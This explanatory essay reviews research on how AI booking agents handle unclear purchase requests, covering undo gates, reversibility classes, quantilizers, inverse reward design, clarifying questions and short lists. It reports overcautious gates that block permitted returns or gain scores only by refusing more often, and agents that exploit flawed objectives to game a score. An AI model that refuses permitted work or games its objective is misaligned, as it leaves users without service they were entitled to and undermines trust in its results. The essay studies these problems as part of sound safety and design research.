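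Zhai and colleagues tested what happens when a user changes the request partway through a simulated task. One agent undid only the work from the first conflicting step onward, and another undid everything and started again. They scored 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale, but the first agent threw away 0.78 completed steps per run and the second 11.41. The first agent scored 3.70 when all its tools took actions that were harmless or could be exactly undone, and 2.92 when only a quarter did. Part of the drop probably came from harder tasks, since the score of an agent that knew the revised request from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36. Zhai and colleagues conclude that better planning can't remove the loss from an action already taken, but that better tools can, as can leaving the irreversible steps until last. For the Chicago trip, that means paying as late as possible.

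Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and give each action a score from 0 to 1. For a compensable action, the score is

w × (1 − loss)

where w is how confident the person who wrote the entry is in it, and the loss can be a cancellation fee. Their gate refuses any action that scores below 0.80. If the loss is the share of the price that the user can't recover and w is 1, a $300 ticket with 80% credit just passes and one with 75% credit fails, however sure the agent is that the user wants it. A $5,000 ticket with a 10% cancellation fee passes even though the user could lose $500, while a $9 cable that the shop won't take back fails.

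Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tests, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points (out of 1) and the two strongest scored lower than without the gate. In the shop tests, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges because it treated them as having irreversible outside effects, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. This is a serious fault because the gate is meant to keep mistakes correctable, and shoppers correct mistakes by returning goods.

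The airline gains may come from refusing more often rather than from judging reversibility. In a separate test with one model, a version that treated every change as irreversible, and so refused almost all of them, gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues accept that they have not shown an advantage over simply refusing more often.

### "Can You Undo It?" and approval prompts

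*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), from November, contains the most detailed of these schemes. It defines five classes and suggests a rule for each on when an agent may act alone. The last column of the table applies these definitions to travel.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Travel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Act alone | Looking up fares |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify the user | Editing a private itinerary |
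| R2 | Compensable at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Buying a refundable ticket |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Buying a ticket that the airline refunds only after reviewing a claim |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | Buying a non-refundable ticket with no credit |

R1 requires that there is a full record of the earlier state, that the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A refundable ticket can't be R1, because the airline has taken the money and has to send it back itself. The ticket may not qualify as R2 either, because a refund doesn't prove that the other consequences are limited. If the user has since booked a non-refundable hotel near O'Hare, cancelling the flight won't recover the cost of the room. Waghmare and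 Sufi found a similar problem with files. In all four test files, restoring a saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work.

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use and labelled only 18 of them R2, or compensable. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 kept their original label and 67 moved to a more cautious class. Only five of the 18 R2 tools kept their label, while eleven moved to a more cautious class. Sufi left the other two, one for setting up a payment recipient and one for converting currency, unrated for lack of evidence. The class that includes refunds seems to be among the hardest to apply consistently.

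Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to count where their gate would have required approval. They compared it with a simple rule that requires approval before any action that changes something. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, their gate would have required approval every time and the simple rule 18 times. All 11 extra cases came from treating web access as a possible data leak, which has little to do with refunds.

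The classes did not reduce the number of approval prompts. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have triggered 1,904 prompts and the simple rule 1,895. Each would have triggered 332 in the airline runs and 776 in the shop runs. One reason is that the gate requires approval at R2 and above, so a refundable ticket triggers the same prompt as a non-refundable one. A pre-approved budget for compensable actions could change that, but the replay did not include one. Until someone tests such a budget, there is no evidence that buying refundable versions would spare users any interruptions.

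### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The developers' guidance is much less specific. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025, October 27 version), which sets out how its models should behave, distinguishes misreading a user from making an error while carrying out a task. To avoid misreadings, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The Spec lists controlling side effects among the remedies for errors in execution.

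In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an explanation published in March 2026, OpenAI says it expects an agent with underspecified instructions to fill in the details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". A refundable ticket would fit that description, and so might a non-refundable one that the user has approved. The phrase does not specify how much an agent may spend to control side effects.

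Anthropic warns more directly against too much caution in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document tells Claude models to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, read "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to consider standards that the user hasn't stated. It says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of overcaution are as real as those of causing harm. It also stresses the need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes, but in a passage about humanity's transition to powerful AI, where far more is at stake than the price of a flight.

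They also generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, and think rules make most sense when errors are severe. Losing a $300 fare probably isn't that severe for most users. On this reading, Claude should weigh the $60 premium against the likely loss, and a rule of always buying refundable tickets would be hard to justify.

### When waiting is irreversible too

An agent that waits to buy can also lose options. If the O'Hare flight sells out on Tuesday night, the user can't get that seat back, because the agent waited. Penalties that compare each action with doing nothing don't count this loss, since doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. For the user with $400, the adjusted reward for the non-refundable ticket is 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 would buy nothing and lose the fare. In Turner and colleagues' grids, agents with λ above 1 likewise never reached the goal.

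Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but they admit this kind of default is hard to define for every task. For the flight, the default might be that the user reaches Chicago before the conference opens, which almost any traveller would want.

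The best reply to the objection is that the safety case is for reversible actions, and waiting is only sometimes reversible. The $15 hold and the refundable ticket both secure the seat and leave most or all of the money recoverable. If the airline offers either, the agent doesn't have to choose between losing the fare and losing the flight.

If the airline offers only the $300 non-refundable ticket, both buying and waiting could lead to a loss the agent can't undo, so it has to compare how large the losses could be. If similar flights will still be available tomorrow for $50 more, waiting risks $50 and buying risks $300, so a cautious agent waits. If this is the last flight that arrives in time, waiting could make the user miss the conference, so a cautious agent buys. The agent can reach both conclusions without a precise value for p, but it needs a rough idea of how much the conference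 matters to the user.

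## The safety case for limited optimization

A refundable ticket helps the user recover from a bad choice. Another group of AI safety proposals is meant to prevent bad choices by limiting how hard the agent pursues its objective.

Suppose the user writes only, "Get me to Chicago for Thursday's conference, cheap." An agent that searches every itinerary on sale finds one for $89 with a nineteen-hour layover. This is the cheapest way to arrive on time, so it meets the request. The user didn't rule out long layovers, probably because it never occurred to them that anyone would book one.

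Searching harder makes this kind of result more likely. An agent comparing ten popular flights would probably never see the $89 ticket, but comparing thousands will turn up the tickets that are cheap because of something most people wouldn't accept.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in 2014, in a passage that Taylor et al. (2016) quote. A system that optimizes an objective covering only some of the things it can vary will often push the others to extreme values. Here the objective covers the price but not the travel time.

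The error in the objective can be very small. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when there are finitely many outcomes and people regard none of them as perfect, an agent can value all but one exactly as people do and still bring about the worst outcome if it optimizes strongly enough. An agent choosing among 200 itineraries could score 199 correctly and still buy the worst one if it gave that one the highest score. The theorem shows that such an error is possible, not that it is likely. It seems quite likely for cheap flights, because the long layover makes the ticket both bad and cheap.

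The proposed remedy is to optimize less hard, which researchers call *mild optimization*.

### Satisficing and quantilizers

The oldest form of mild optimization is *satisficing*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficing agent takes the first option that passes some threshold, such as the first ticket under $350. This works if the agent finds ordinary options before extreme ones, which isn't guaranteed. Taylor and her co-authors imagine a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which would pass. Flight searches have the same weakness when the website sorts by price, because the first ticket under $350 is then the cheapest one, at $89.

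Jessica Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of ordinary choices. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the method. The agent starts with a set of actions, weighted for example by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by its own score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random according to the original weights. The agent imitates people if q is 100%, and picks the highest-scoring action that anyone takes as q approaches zero.

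The method limits how much harm a faulty score can do. Let D(a) be the probability that an ordinary person chooses action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q leaves probabilities that add up to only q, so the agent has to divide each of them by q to make them add up to one. The discarded actions get zero. For every action, therefore,

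Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning whatever the user dislikes about it that the score leaves out. As long as c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary choices.

Suppose travellers on this route usually book one of 200 itineraries, each equally often, and two of them (1%) would be unacceptable to the user. With q at 10%, the agent keeps the 20 cheapest and picks one at random. In the worst case, both bad itineraries are among the 20, and the agent has a 10% chance of buying one of them. An agent that always bought the cheapest itinerary would buy a bad one every time if the cheapest were bad.

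The agent doesn't have to know what is wrong with the bad itineraries. The limit is the same whether the hidden problem is a layover, a distant airport or a ban on cabin bags. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

Someone still has to choose q, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate the expected error and the acceptable risk. In the flight example, a q of 1% would leave two itineraries, and both could be bad. A q of 50% would limit the chance of a bad ticket to 2%, but the agent would often pay nearly as much as an ordinary traveller.

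The random draw protects against the worst case. Taylor and her co-authors explain that quantilizing is optimal if the hidden costs fall in the worst possible places while staying low for the average action. Sellers could create this situation if they learn that an agent always buys the lowest listed fare, because they can then list a low fare and add the charges later.

Without such an opponent, choosing at random can do harm. Suppose flights to O'Hare and Midway cost the same, and 80% of travellers like this user want O'Hare. An agent that randomly picks O'Hare 80% of the time and Midway 20% of the time will choose the wrong airport 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), while one that always picks O'Hare will be wrong only 20% of the time.

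A quantilizer therefore protects against strange tickets much better than against ordinary misreadings. In the original Chicago booking, there is a 20% chance that the user would reject even the best guess. If users would reject ordinary bookings at least that often, a q of 10% puts the upper limit on the chance of rejection at 200% or more, which is no protection.

### Planning for what the user might have meant

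*Inverse reward design* takes a different approach. The agent can search as hard as it likes, but it doesn't take the stated objective literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the objective that a person writes down as evidence of what the person wants. They assume that people write objectives with certain situations in mind, and choose ones that would lead to good results there:

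P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve the person's true objective in the situations they had in mind. β represents how skilled the person is at writing objectives. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated objective how probable each possible true objective is. If two possible objectives would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, the stated objective gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

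A user who asks for a cheap flight is probably thinking of ordinary flights that take three to six hours. Among those, "the cheapest" and "the cheapest without a night in an airport" are the same ticket, so the word "cheap" isn't evidence that the user would accept a nineteen-hour layover.

The agent then has to choose a ticket without knowing which objective is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing the average result would be the same as planning for a single average objective, so their agent plans for the worst case among the candidate objectives. For example, the agent may not know whether the user values an hour of travel time at nothing, $15 or $40. The table adds the value of the user's time to each fare.

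| Ticket | Time worth nothing | Time worth $15 an hour | Time worth $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $89, 23 hours | $89 | $434 | $1,009 |
| $240, 6 hours | $240 | $330 | $480 |
| $300, 3 hours | $300 | $345 | $420 |

An agent that takes "cheap" literally buys the $89 ticket. One that considers the three values equally likely and minimizes the average cost buys the $240 ticket, which costs the user $350 on average. One that plans for the worst case buys the $300 ticket, which never costs the user more than $420 in total.

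But "worst" depends on what the agent compares each ticket with. It could instead compare each ticket with the best one available for that user, and buy the ticket with the smallest maximum shortfall. The $240 ticket is at most $151 worse than the best one, the $300 ticket at most $211 worse and the $89 ticket at most $589 worse, so the agent buys the $240 ticket. This rule is called *minimax regret*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as a way to discourage overconfidence.

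Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this choice of reference point substantially affected their test results. Comparing everything with the starting state encourages the agent to stay there when it is very unsure, which would leave the user without a ticket. They got their best results by comparing with the average behaviour in the situations the designer had planned for. For a flight, the nearest equivalent is probably a typical booking.

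"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wrote an objective for a robot with only dirt, grass and a target in mind, but the robot had to cross maps that were 5% lava. Robots that took the objective literally often drove into the lava, while those that used the method largely avoided it, even without a feature that identified lava. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because lava could then be labeled as one of these. A booking agent could have similar trouble if a website describes a flight only as "1 stop".

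The method also makes an agent avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Likewise, a cautious booking agent might ignore a new airline's $150 non-stop flight because it has no information about what the user would think of the airline. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to making better use of the agent's uncertainty.

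### Mild purchases that the user can't undo

Mild optimization leads to conservative choices, which are not always reversible. The table compares four purchases on both counts.

| Purchase | Would ordinary travellers choose it? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| $360 refundable evening flight to O'Hare | Yes | Yes |
| $300 non-refundable evening flight to O'Hare | Yes | No |
| $89 flight with a nineteen-hour layover and free cancellation for a day | Rarely | Yes, for a day |
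| The same $89 flight without free cancellation | Rarely | No |

A penalty for irreversible effects would steer the agent away from the second purchase but might allow the third. A quantilizer would usually steer it away from the third but might allow the second.

An agent told only to keep options open might book every refundable seat to Chicago that the user's card can cover. A quantilizer choosing among whole travel plans would almost never do that, because ordinary travellers don't.

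### What limited optimization costs

The main objection to mild optimization is that it makes agents worse at their work. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept the intuition behind mild optimization, that an agent usually has to optimize harder to exploit a flaw in its objective than to do the task as intended. But satisficers and quantilizers restrict planning and execution everywhere, including where the objective has no flaw. Shah and colleagues conclude that performance would drop significantly, and they do not expect the safety gained to justify the loss.

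That is a judgement rather than a measurement. They note that most methods of limiting optimization had not yet been tried in leading AI systems. They name one exception, a form of training that stops an agent from optimizing over long periods and rewards it for steps that a trusted overseer approves of. They call for more experiments on how much performance each method gives up for safety.

Their paper is also about harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, and it leaves out ordinary mistakes, which they think developers can handle with normal safety engineering. The loss of performance they worry about matters most in work such as medical research, where the best plan may be one that nobody has tried. Booking a flight rarely calls for an original plan, so mildness there mostly means a higher fare. If the 20 cheapest of the 200 itineraries average $200, and the cheapest one the user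 would accept is $150, the quantilizer overpays by about $50.

The agent can also limit its optimization for some decisions and not others. Once it has chosen a flight, it can search without limit for the airline's lowest price on that seat with the same conditions, because a lower price for an identical ticket has no hidden drawback. MIRI mentions a similar idea of Taylor's, in which a quantilizer has to keep its impact low only within a chosen domain.

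Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more favourable to constraints in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent whose fixed objective captures its designer's wishes imperfectly. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings, such as an untrained robot that falls over, is useless but harmless. Under their assumptions, a highly capable agent does far worse because it finds extreme ways to satisfy the flawed objective. The designer could prevent this only by supplying an impractical amount of information about what they want.

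They then look at agents between these extremes. The agent chooses its behaviour P to maximize

λ × (expected score on the stated objective) − KL(P‖P₀)

P₀ is the harmless baseline, and KL measures how far P has moved from it. λ is the optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the agent sticks to the baseline, and when λ is very high, it behaves almost like an unconstrained optimizer. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, there is some objective and some positive λ for which the agent outperforms the baseline on average. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

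The theorem gives no method for finding that λ, and it doesn't guarantee that every imperfect objective has one. Marklund and colleagues also agree that constraints reduce the value an AI system can produce. They point out that developers already use one such constraint, penalizing a language model for moving too far from its original version during later training.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the constrained agent with different alternatives. Shah and colleagues compare it with a capable agent that other safety methods keep in check, which would be more useful than the constrained one. Marklund and colleagues compare it with a harmless agent that does nothing useful and with a capable agent that pursues a flawed objective without correction.

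Little of the argument about catastrophe applies to a $300 purchase, because the argument depends on there being far too many possible outcomes for a designer to describe the safe ones. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them. A traveler choosing among 200 itineraries could cover them all with 200 yes-or-no answers, and a rule such as "no overnight layovers" might be enough.

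The worst loss is also limited, which affects whether a quantilizer is the best choice. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee when there is a limit to how much better an option can be than its score suggests, but no limit to how much worse. If only the losses are limited, either taking the top-scoring option or imitating people offers a better guarantee. For a flight, both gains and losses are limited, so neither result determines which method is best.

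In the flight example, suppose that ordinary fares average $300, the cheapest tenth average $200, and 1% of ordinary bookings are unacceptable. Suppose also that the unacceptable itineraries are among the cheapest and include the $89 ticket. The table shows the most each strategy could then cost on average, including a replacement if the first ticket is unacceptable.

| What happens after a bad purchase | Imitate ordinary travellers | Quantilizer with q = 10% | Always buy the cheapest |
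|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, $150 replacement | $301 | $206 | $150 |
| No refund, $150 replacement | $302 | $215 | $239 |
| No refund, $500 last-minute replacement | $305 | $250 | $589 |

Without a refund, the quantilizer does better than both extremes, as Goldilocks' Law would suggest. With a full refund, the cheapest ticket is the best first choice, because the user can cancel it, mention the layover and let the agent try again. The break-even point is a loss of about $123 per bad purchase. If someone notices mistakes in time, mild optimization and refunds can therefore partly replace each other, and an agent has less reason to limit its optimization when mistakes cost little to fix.

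Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games. In one, the agent was supposed to drive a car to a finish line, but its score rewarded it for being far to the right, so an ordinary learning agent parked on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers that learned from recordings of human players did better than the ordinary agent in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation in one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. This is modest evidence for quantilizers, since much of the benefit may come from copying people.

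### Where the ordinary choices come from

A quantilizer is only as safe as the choices it draws from, which Taylor and her co-authors consider the main problem with the method. It needs a set of choices where a random draw from the whole set is safe and a random draw from the top 1% is good enough to do the job.

The set of flights a booking agent chooses from has to reflect what people book, not just what is on sale. A website might list 200 itineraries, including 60 that involve a night in an airport and that hardly anyone books. If those 60 are also the cheapest, an agent that picks from the cheapest 20 will buy one of them every time. Airlines and travel websites have much better records of what people book than an agent does.

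The base distribution also has to consist of bookings, not ways of searching. MIRI raises the worry that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do its work, and suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if people would find such a step bizarre. But sorting flights by price is ordinary, so an agent that imitates how people search may hand the decision to a tool that maximizes and end up with the $89 ticket anyway.

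Without booking records, the agent could ask a language model what a typical traveller would book. A writer at Forethought, a research organization, said in a reply to newsletter readers that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A booking service may not need to train one, since ordinary software could collect the model's suggestions, rank them and make the random draw. But this wouldn't work if the model suggested the same O'Hare flight every time, because the software would have no alternatives to rank.

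Other travellers' choices also suit some users badly. Suppose 30% of ordinary itineraries have connections too short for a passenger who uses a wheelchair. With q at 10%, the guarantee limits the risk of such a connection only to ten times 30%, which is more than 100%, so it gives no protection. The cheapest tickets may well be those with the shortest connections, so the agent could do worse for this passenger than by picking an ordinary itinerary at random.

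The passenger's own past bookings would fit better, but there may be very few. If there are only eight, the top 10% is less than one booking. An agent could use bookings by people with similar needs, but it would have to know what those needs are, and then it could simply rule out the short connections.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent uses it repeatedly. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly. If the agent makes five independent bookings for a single trip, each with up to a 10% chance of being unacceptable, the chance that at least one is unacceptable could reach 41%. For ordinary bookings with a 1% chance each, it is about 5%.

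The problem could grow if agents make most bookings, because next year's records of ordinary choices would then include this year's quantilized ones. If an agent picks from the cheapest 10% of bookings that earlier agents already drew from the cheapest 10%, the upper limit on the share of unacceptable tickets rises from 1% to 10% after the first selection and to 100% after the second. To avoid this, the service would have to keep using records of what people chose for themselves, and those records would gradually go out of date.

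Finally, some users do want the extreme option. A student with $120 to spend may want the $89 ticket despite the layover, because it's the only way to get to the conference. The quantilizer, drawing from the 20 cheapest itineraries, would buy it only one time in twenty. Records of other travellers can show the agent how rare such users are, but to tell whether this user is one of them, the agent would need to know more about the user or ask.

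## The case for asking or offering a short list

The user usually knows which airport they want and can say so in a minute, so asking might prevent the mistake that the airline charges $60 to insure against. Supporters of asking also argue that, whatever the price, the user should choose between reasonable readings of a request, however well the agent guesses, because the trip and the money belong to the user.

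Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes an agent of this kind, planned with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. In its example, a user with a broken dishwasher asks for an energy-efficient model that fits the kitchen. The agent sends a short list and orders a machine only after the user picks one. Many shoppers seem to want this step. In a survey by the software company Salesforce, cited in AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, people stressed that they want to approve purchases before an agent makes them.

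### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much an answer would improve the expected result of a decision. For a purchase, it is easiest to calculate from losses:

value of information = lowest expected loss without the answer − lowest expected loss with it

The second term is an average over the answers the user might give, since the agent doesn't yet know which it will hear.

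An immediate answer that settles everything about the Chicago flight cuts the expected loss to zero, so it is worth the full amount of that loss. That amount is $60 if the airline sells only the non-refundable fare, $48 if it also sells the refundable one, and $12 if a cancelled ticket earns an 80% credit that the user can spend. These figures assume that someone would cancel every unwanted ticket in time.

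An agent gains less from asking a question when hedging costs little, and less from hedging once the user has answered. If the user has just confirmed the flight, the agent has little reason to pay $60 for a refundable ticket, unless the user's plans might change.

Most questions remove only some of the uncertainty. If the agent asks "O'Hare or Midway?" and the answer cuts the chance that the user rejects the ticket from 20% to 10%, the non-refundable ticket becomes the cheaper choice, with an expected loss of $30. The question is worth $30 if the refundable fare isn't on sale and $18 if it is. A question about the seat row is worth nothing if the user would take the flight in any row, even if the answer is clear.

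Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model by rewarding it for questions whose answers raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. In simulated customer service, this raised success rates by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. But a reward based only on information gained doesn't distinguish a fact that could save $300 from one that could save $5.

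The agent also has to subtract the cost of asking. Suppose the interruption costs the user $2 in time and concentration, and there is a 30% chance that every fare rises by $50 before the reply. Asking first then costs $17 on average, compared with $51 for buying the refundable ticket at once, so asking saves $34. The $51 is slightly higher than before because a replacement ticket might also be more expensive. If fares are more likely to rise than that, the agent can place a hold while it waits for the answer.

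For a $9 charging cable that the shop won't take back, the same 20% chance of rejection means an expected loss of $1.80. That is less than the $2 cost of an interruption, so the agent should buy the cable without asking.

### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned this comparison into a rule for software. His example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut estimated from each opened email how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

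Let g be the probability that the user has a certain goal G. The agent can act (A) or not act (¬A), and u is the value of each outcome to the user. The two options have these expected values:

acting: g × u(A, G) + (1 − g) × u(A, ¬G)

not acting: g × u(¬A, G) + (1 − g) × u(¬A, ¬G)

Setting them equal gives the probability above which the agent should act:

g* = harm/(harm + benefit)

where harm = u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G) and benefit = u(A, G) − u(¬A, G). Harm is what an unwanted action costs the user, and benefit is what a wanted one gains.

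Asking is usually better than taking an action the user doesn't want and worse than taking one they do, so it is the best choice when the probability that they want the action is in the middle. The option to ask replaces the single threshold for acting with two. The agent does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

Suppose the agent sees the conference invitation in the user's email and considers buying the $300 non-refundable ticket, though the user hasn't requested a flight. If it buys the ticket and the user doesn't want it, the user loses $300. If it does nothing and the user does want to go, the user books later for $50 more. An agent that can't ask should therefore buy only if the probability that the user wants the ticket is above about 86% (300/350). If asking costs $2 and gets an immediate answer, the agent should do nothing when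 that probability is below 4%, buy when it is above 99.3%, and ask in between.

Once the user has requested a flight, doing nothing no longer makes sense, and an agent that is 80% sure of its guess should ask. For the $9 cable, the threshold for buying without asking is 78%, so an agent that is 80% sure should buy it.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Doing nothing can be worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers that threshold. LookOut let users set the thresholds. It also waited longer to make an offer after a longer message, because Horvitz had found that people took longer to turn to their calendar after reading one. If fares are steady, a purchasing agent could likewise wait until the user's meeting ends before asking its question.

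When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help because doing less, but correctly, saves the user from undoing a bad guess. A short list gives the same kind of help with a purchase. The agent cuts thousands of flights down to three and lets the user choose.

### The short list as a question

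A short list reduces the risk of a wrong guess because only one option on it has to be acceptable. It also serves as a question, because the user's choice tells the agent something about their preferences. When Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 real shopping queries to several AI assistants for *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, most of the answers that recommended products also included a question for the user.

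The two purposes seem to conflict. The flights most likely to please the user may be so similar that the choice between them reveals nothing, while a revealing question might include flights that hardly anyone would take. But Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best list to recommend is also the best question to ask. They compare two values of a list:

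- Its value as a recommendation is how good the user's favourite item on the list is, averaged over what the user might want.
- Its value as a question is how good the agent's best single recommendation would be after hearing the user's pick, averaged over the possible picks.

The proof starts with any question of the form "Which of these three do you prefer?" The agent makes a new list of the flights it would recommend after each possible answer. A user who chooses from this list does at least as well as if the agent had chosen for them, so offering the new list is worth at least as much as asking the question. Therefore, no question of this form can be worth more than offering the best list.

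The best list is rarely the one with the highest-scoring items. Suppose three evening flights to O'Hare leave an hour apart on Wednesday, and there is also an evening flight to Midway and an early one on Thursday. They all cost the same, and an hour either way doesn't matter to the user. The agent thinks the user belongs to one of these groups:

| What the user would accept | Probability |
|---|---|
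| Wednesday evening, either airport | 50% |
| Wednesday evening, O'Hare only | 30% |
| Wednesday evening, Midway only | 10% |
| Early Thursday only | 6% |
| None of these flights | 4% |

Each O'Hare flight has an 80% chance of being acceptable, the Midway flight 60% and the Thursday flight 6%, so a list of the three highest-scoring flights contains only the three to O'Hare. That list has an 80% chance of including a flight the user would accept, the same as a single O'Hare flight. The agent also learns nothing about the airport or the day from the user's pick, so offering the list has no value.

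A list with one flight of each kind has a 96% chance of including an acceptable one, even though the Thursday flight scores very badly by itself. If the agent buys the non-refundable ticket the user picks, and users in the last group pick something anyway, the expected loss is $12, which is $36 less than if the agent bought the refundable ticket without asking.

*On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the full version of the proof and the conditions under which the best list to recommend is also the best question to ask. The result is exact if users always pick the item they like best. It also holds, for lists up to a given length, if users pick each of the other items by mistake with the same small probability. If they are more likely to confuse items they value about equally, the best list is only nearly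 the best question. The proof considers only the next question, so it doesn't cover an agent that plans a series of questions.

The proof also compares lists only with other questions that ask the user to choose from the same number of items. It doesn't cover questions like "When does your first session start?", which could be more useful than any list of three flights. But Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often form their preferences while choosing. A user who hadn't considered flying on Thursday may see the 6 a.m. flight and realise they would rather sleep at home.

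The result also saves a lot of computing time. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports a test with 506 products in which finding the best question exactly took two weeks, while building a good list one item at a time took about a second.

### How long the list should be

Each extra flight on the list usually helps less than the one before, but the user still has to read it. If the airline sells only non-refundable tickets, the expected loss is $60 with just the O'Hare flight, $30 with Midway added, and $12 with early Thursday added as well. A fourth flight could save at most $12, and probably less, since the users still without an acceptable flight may all need different ones.

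*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models the trade-off between the effort a user spends describing what they want and the effort they spend looking through a longer list. If the agent draws its suggestions at random from its beliefs about the user, a mixture of the two is often best. If it can weight the list towards what the user wrote, then for products with many features it is best to rely entirely on whichever takes less effort.

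In one of their examples, a product with 15 relevant features calls for a list of 15 items. The list can be that long partly because they assume that the effort of searching grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from eight items to sixteen adds no more effort than going from two to four. Experiments suggest that shoppers often lose patience before the end of a list that long.

Offering people more options can make them less likely to buy anything, an effect researchers call *choice overload*. In Iyengar and Lepper's classic experiment, published in 2000, a grocery store offered customers either 6 or 24 jams to taste. The larger display attracted more people, but only about 3% of those who stopped at it bought jam, compared with about 30% at the smaller one.

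Later work found no such general rule. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, and more options hurt in some experiments and helped in others. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015) covered 99 observations and 7,202 people, and explained much of the disagreement by four factors: how complex the options are, how hard the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they want from the choice.

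The third factor is especially relevant to unclear requests. People who are surer of their preferences suffer less from overload, as *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) notes in its review of this research. A user who always wanted Midway but forgot to say so can quickly find it in a list of six flights. Someone who left out the airport because they hadn't thought about it may find six flights tiring. The same review reports that more information about each option can improve decisions even where more options make them worse. So the agent should probably show the airport, baggage allowance and arrival time for three flights before it adds a fourth.

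The largest experiment is also the least favourable to long lists. In 2020, the Chinese retailer Alibaba sent follow-up messages to shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it. More than 1.6 million people saw the messages, which showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Purchases were highest with two products and fell with three or four, especially for expensive items, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. About two-thirds of the fall came from people who didn't start looking.

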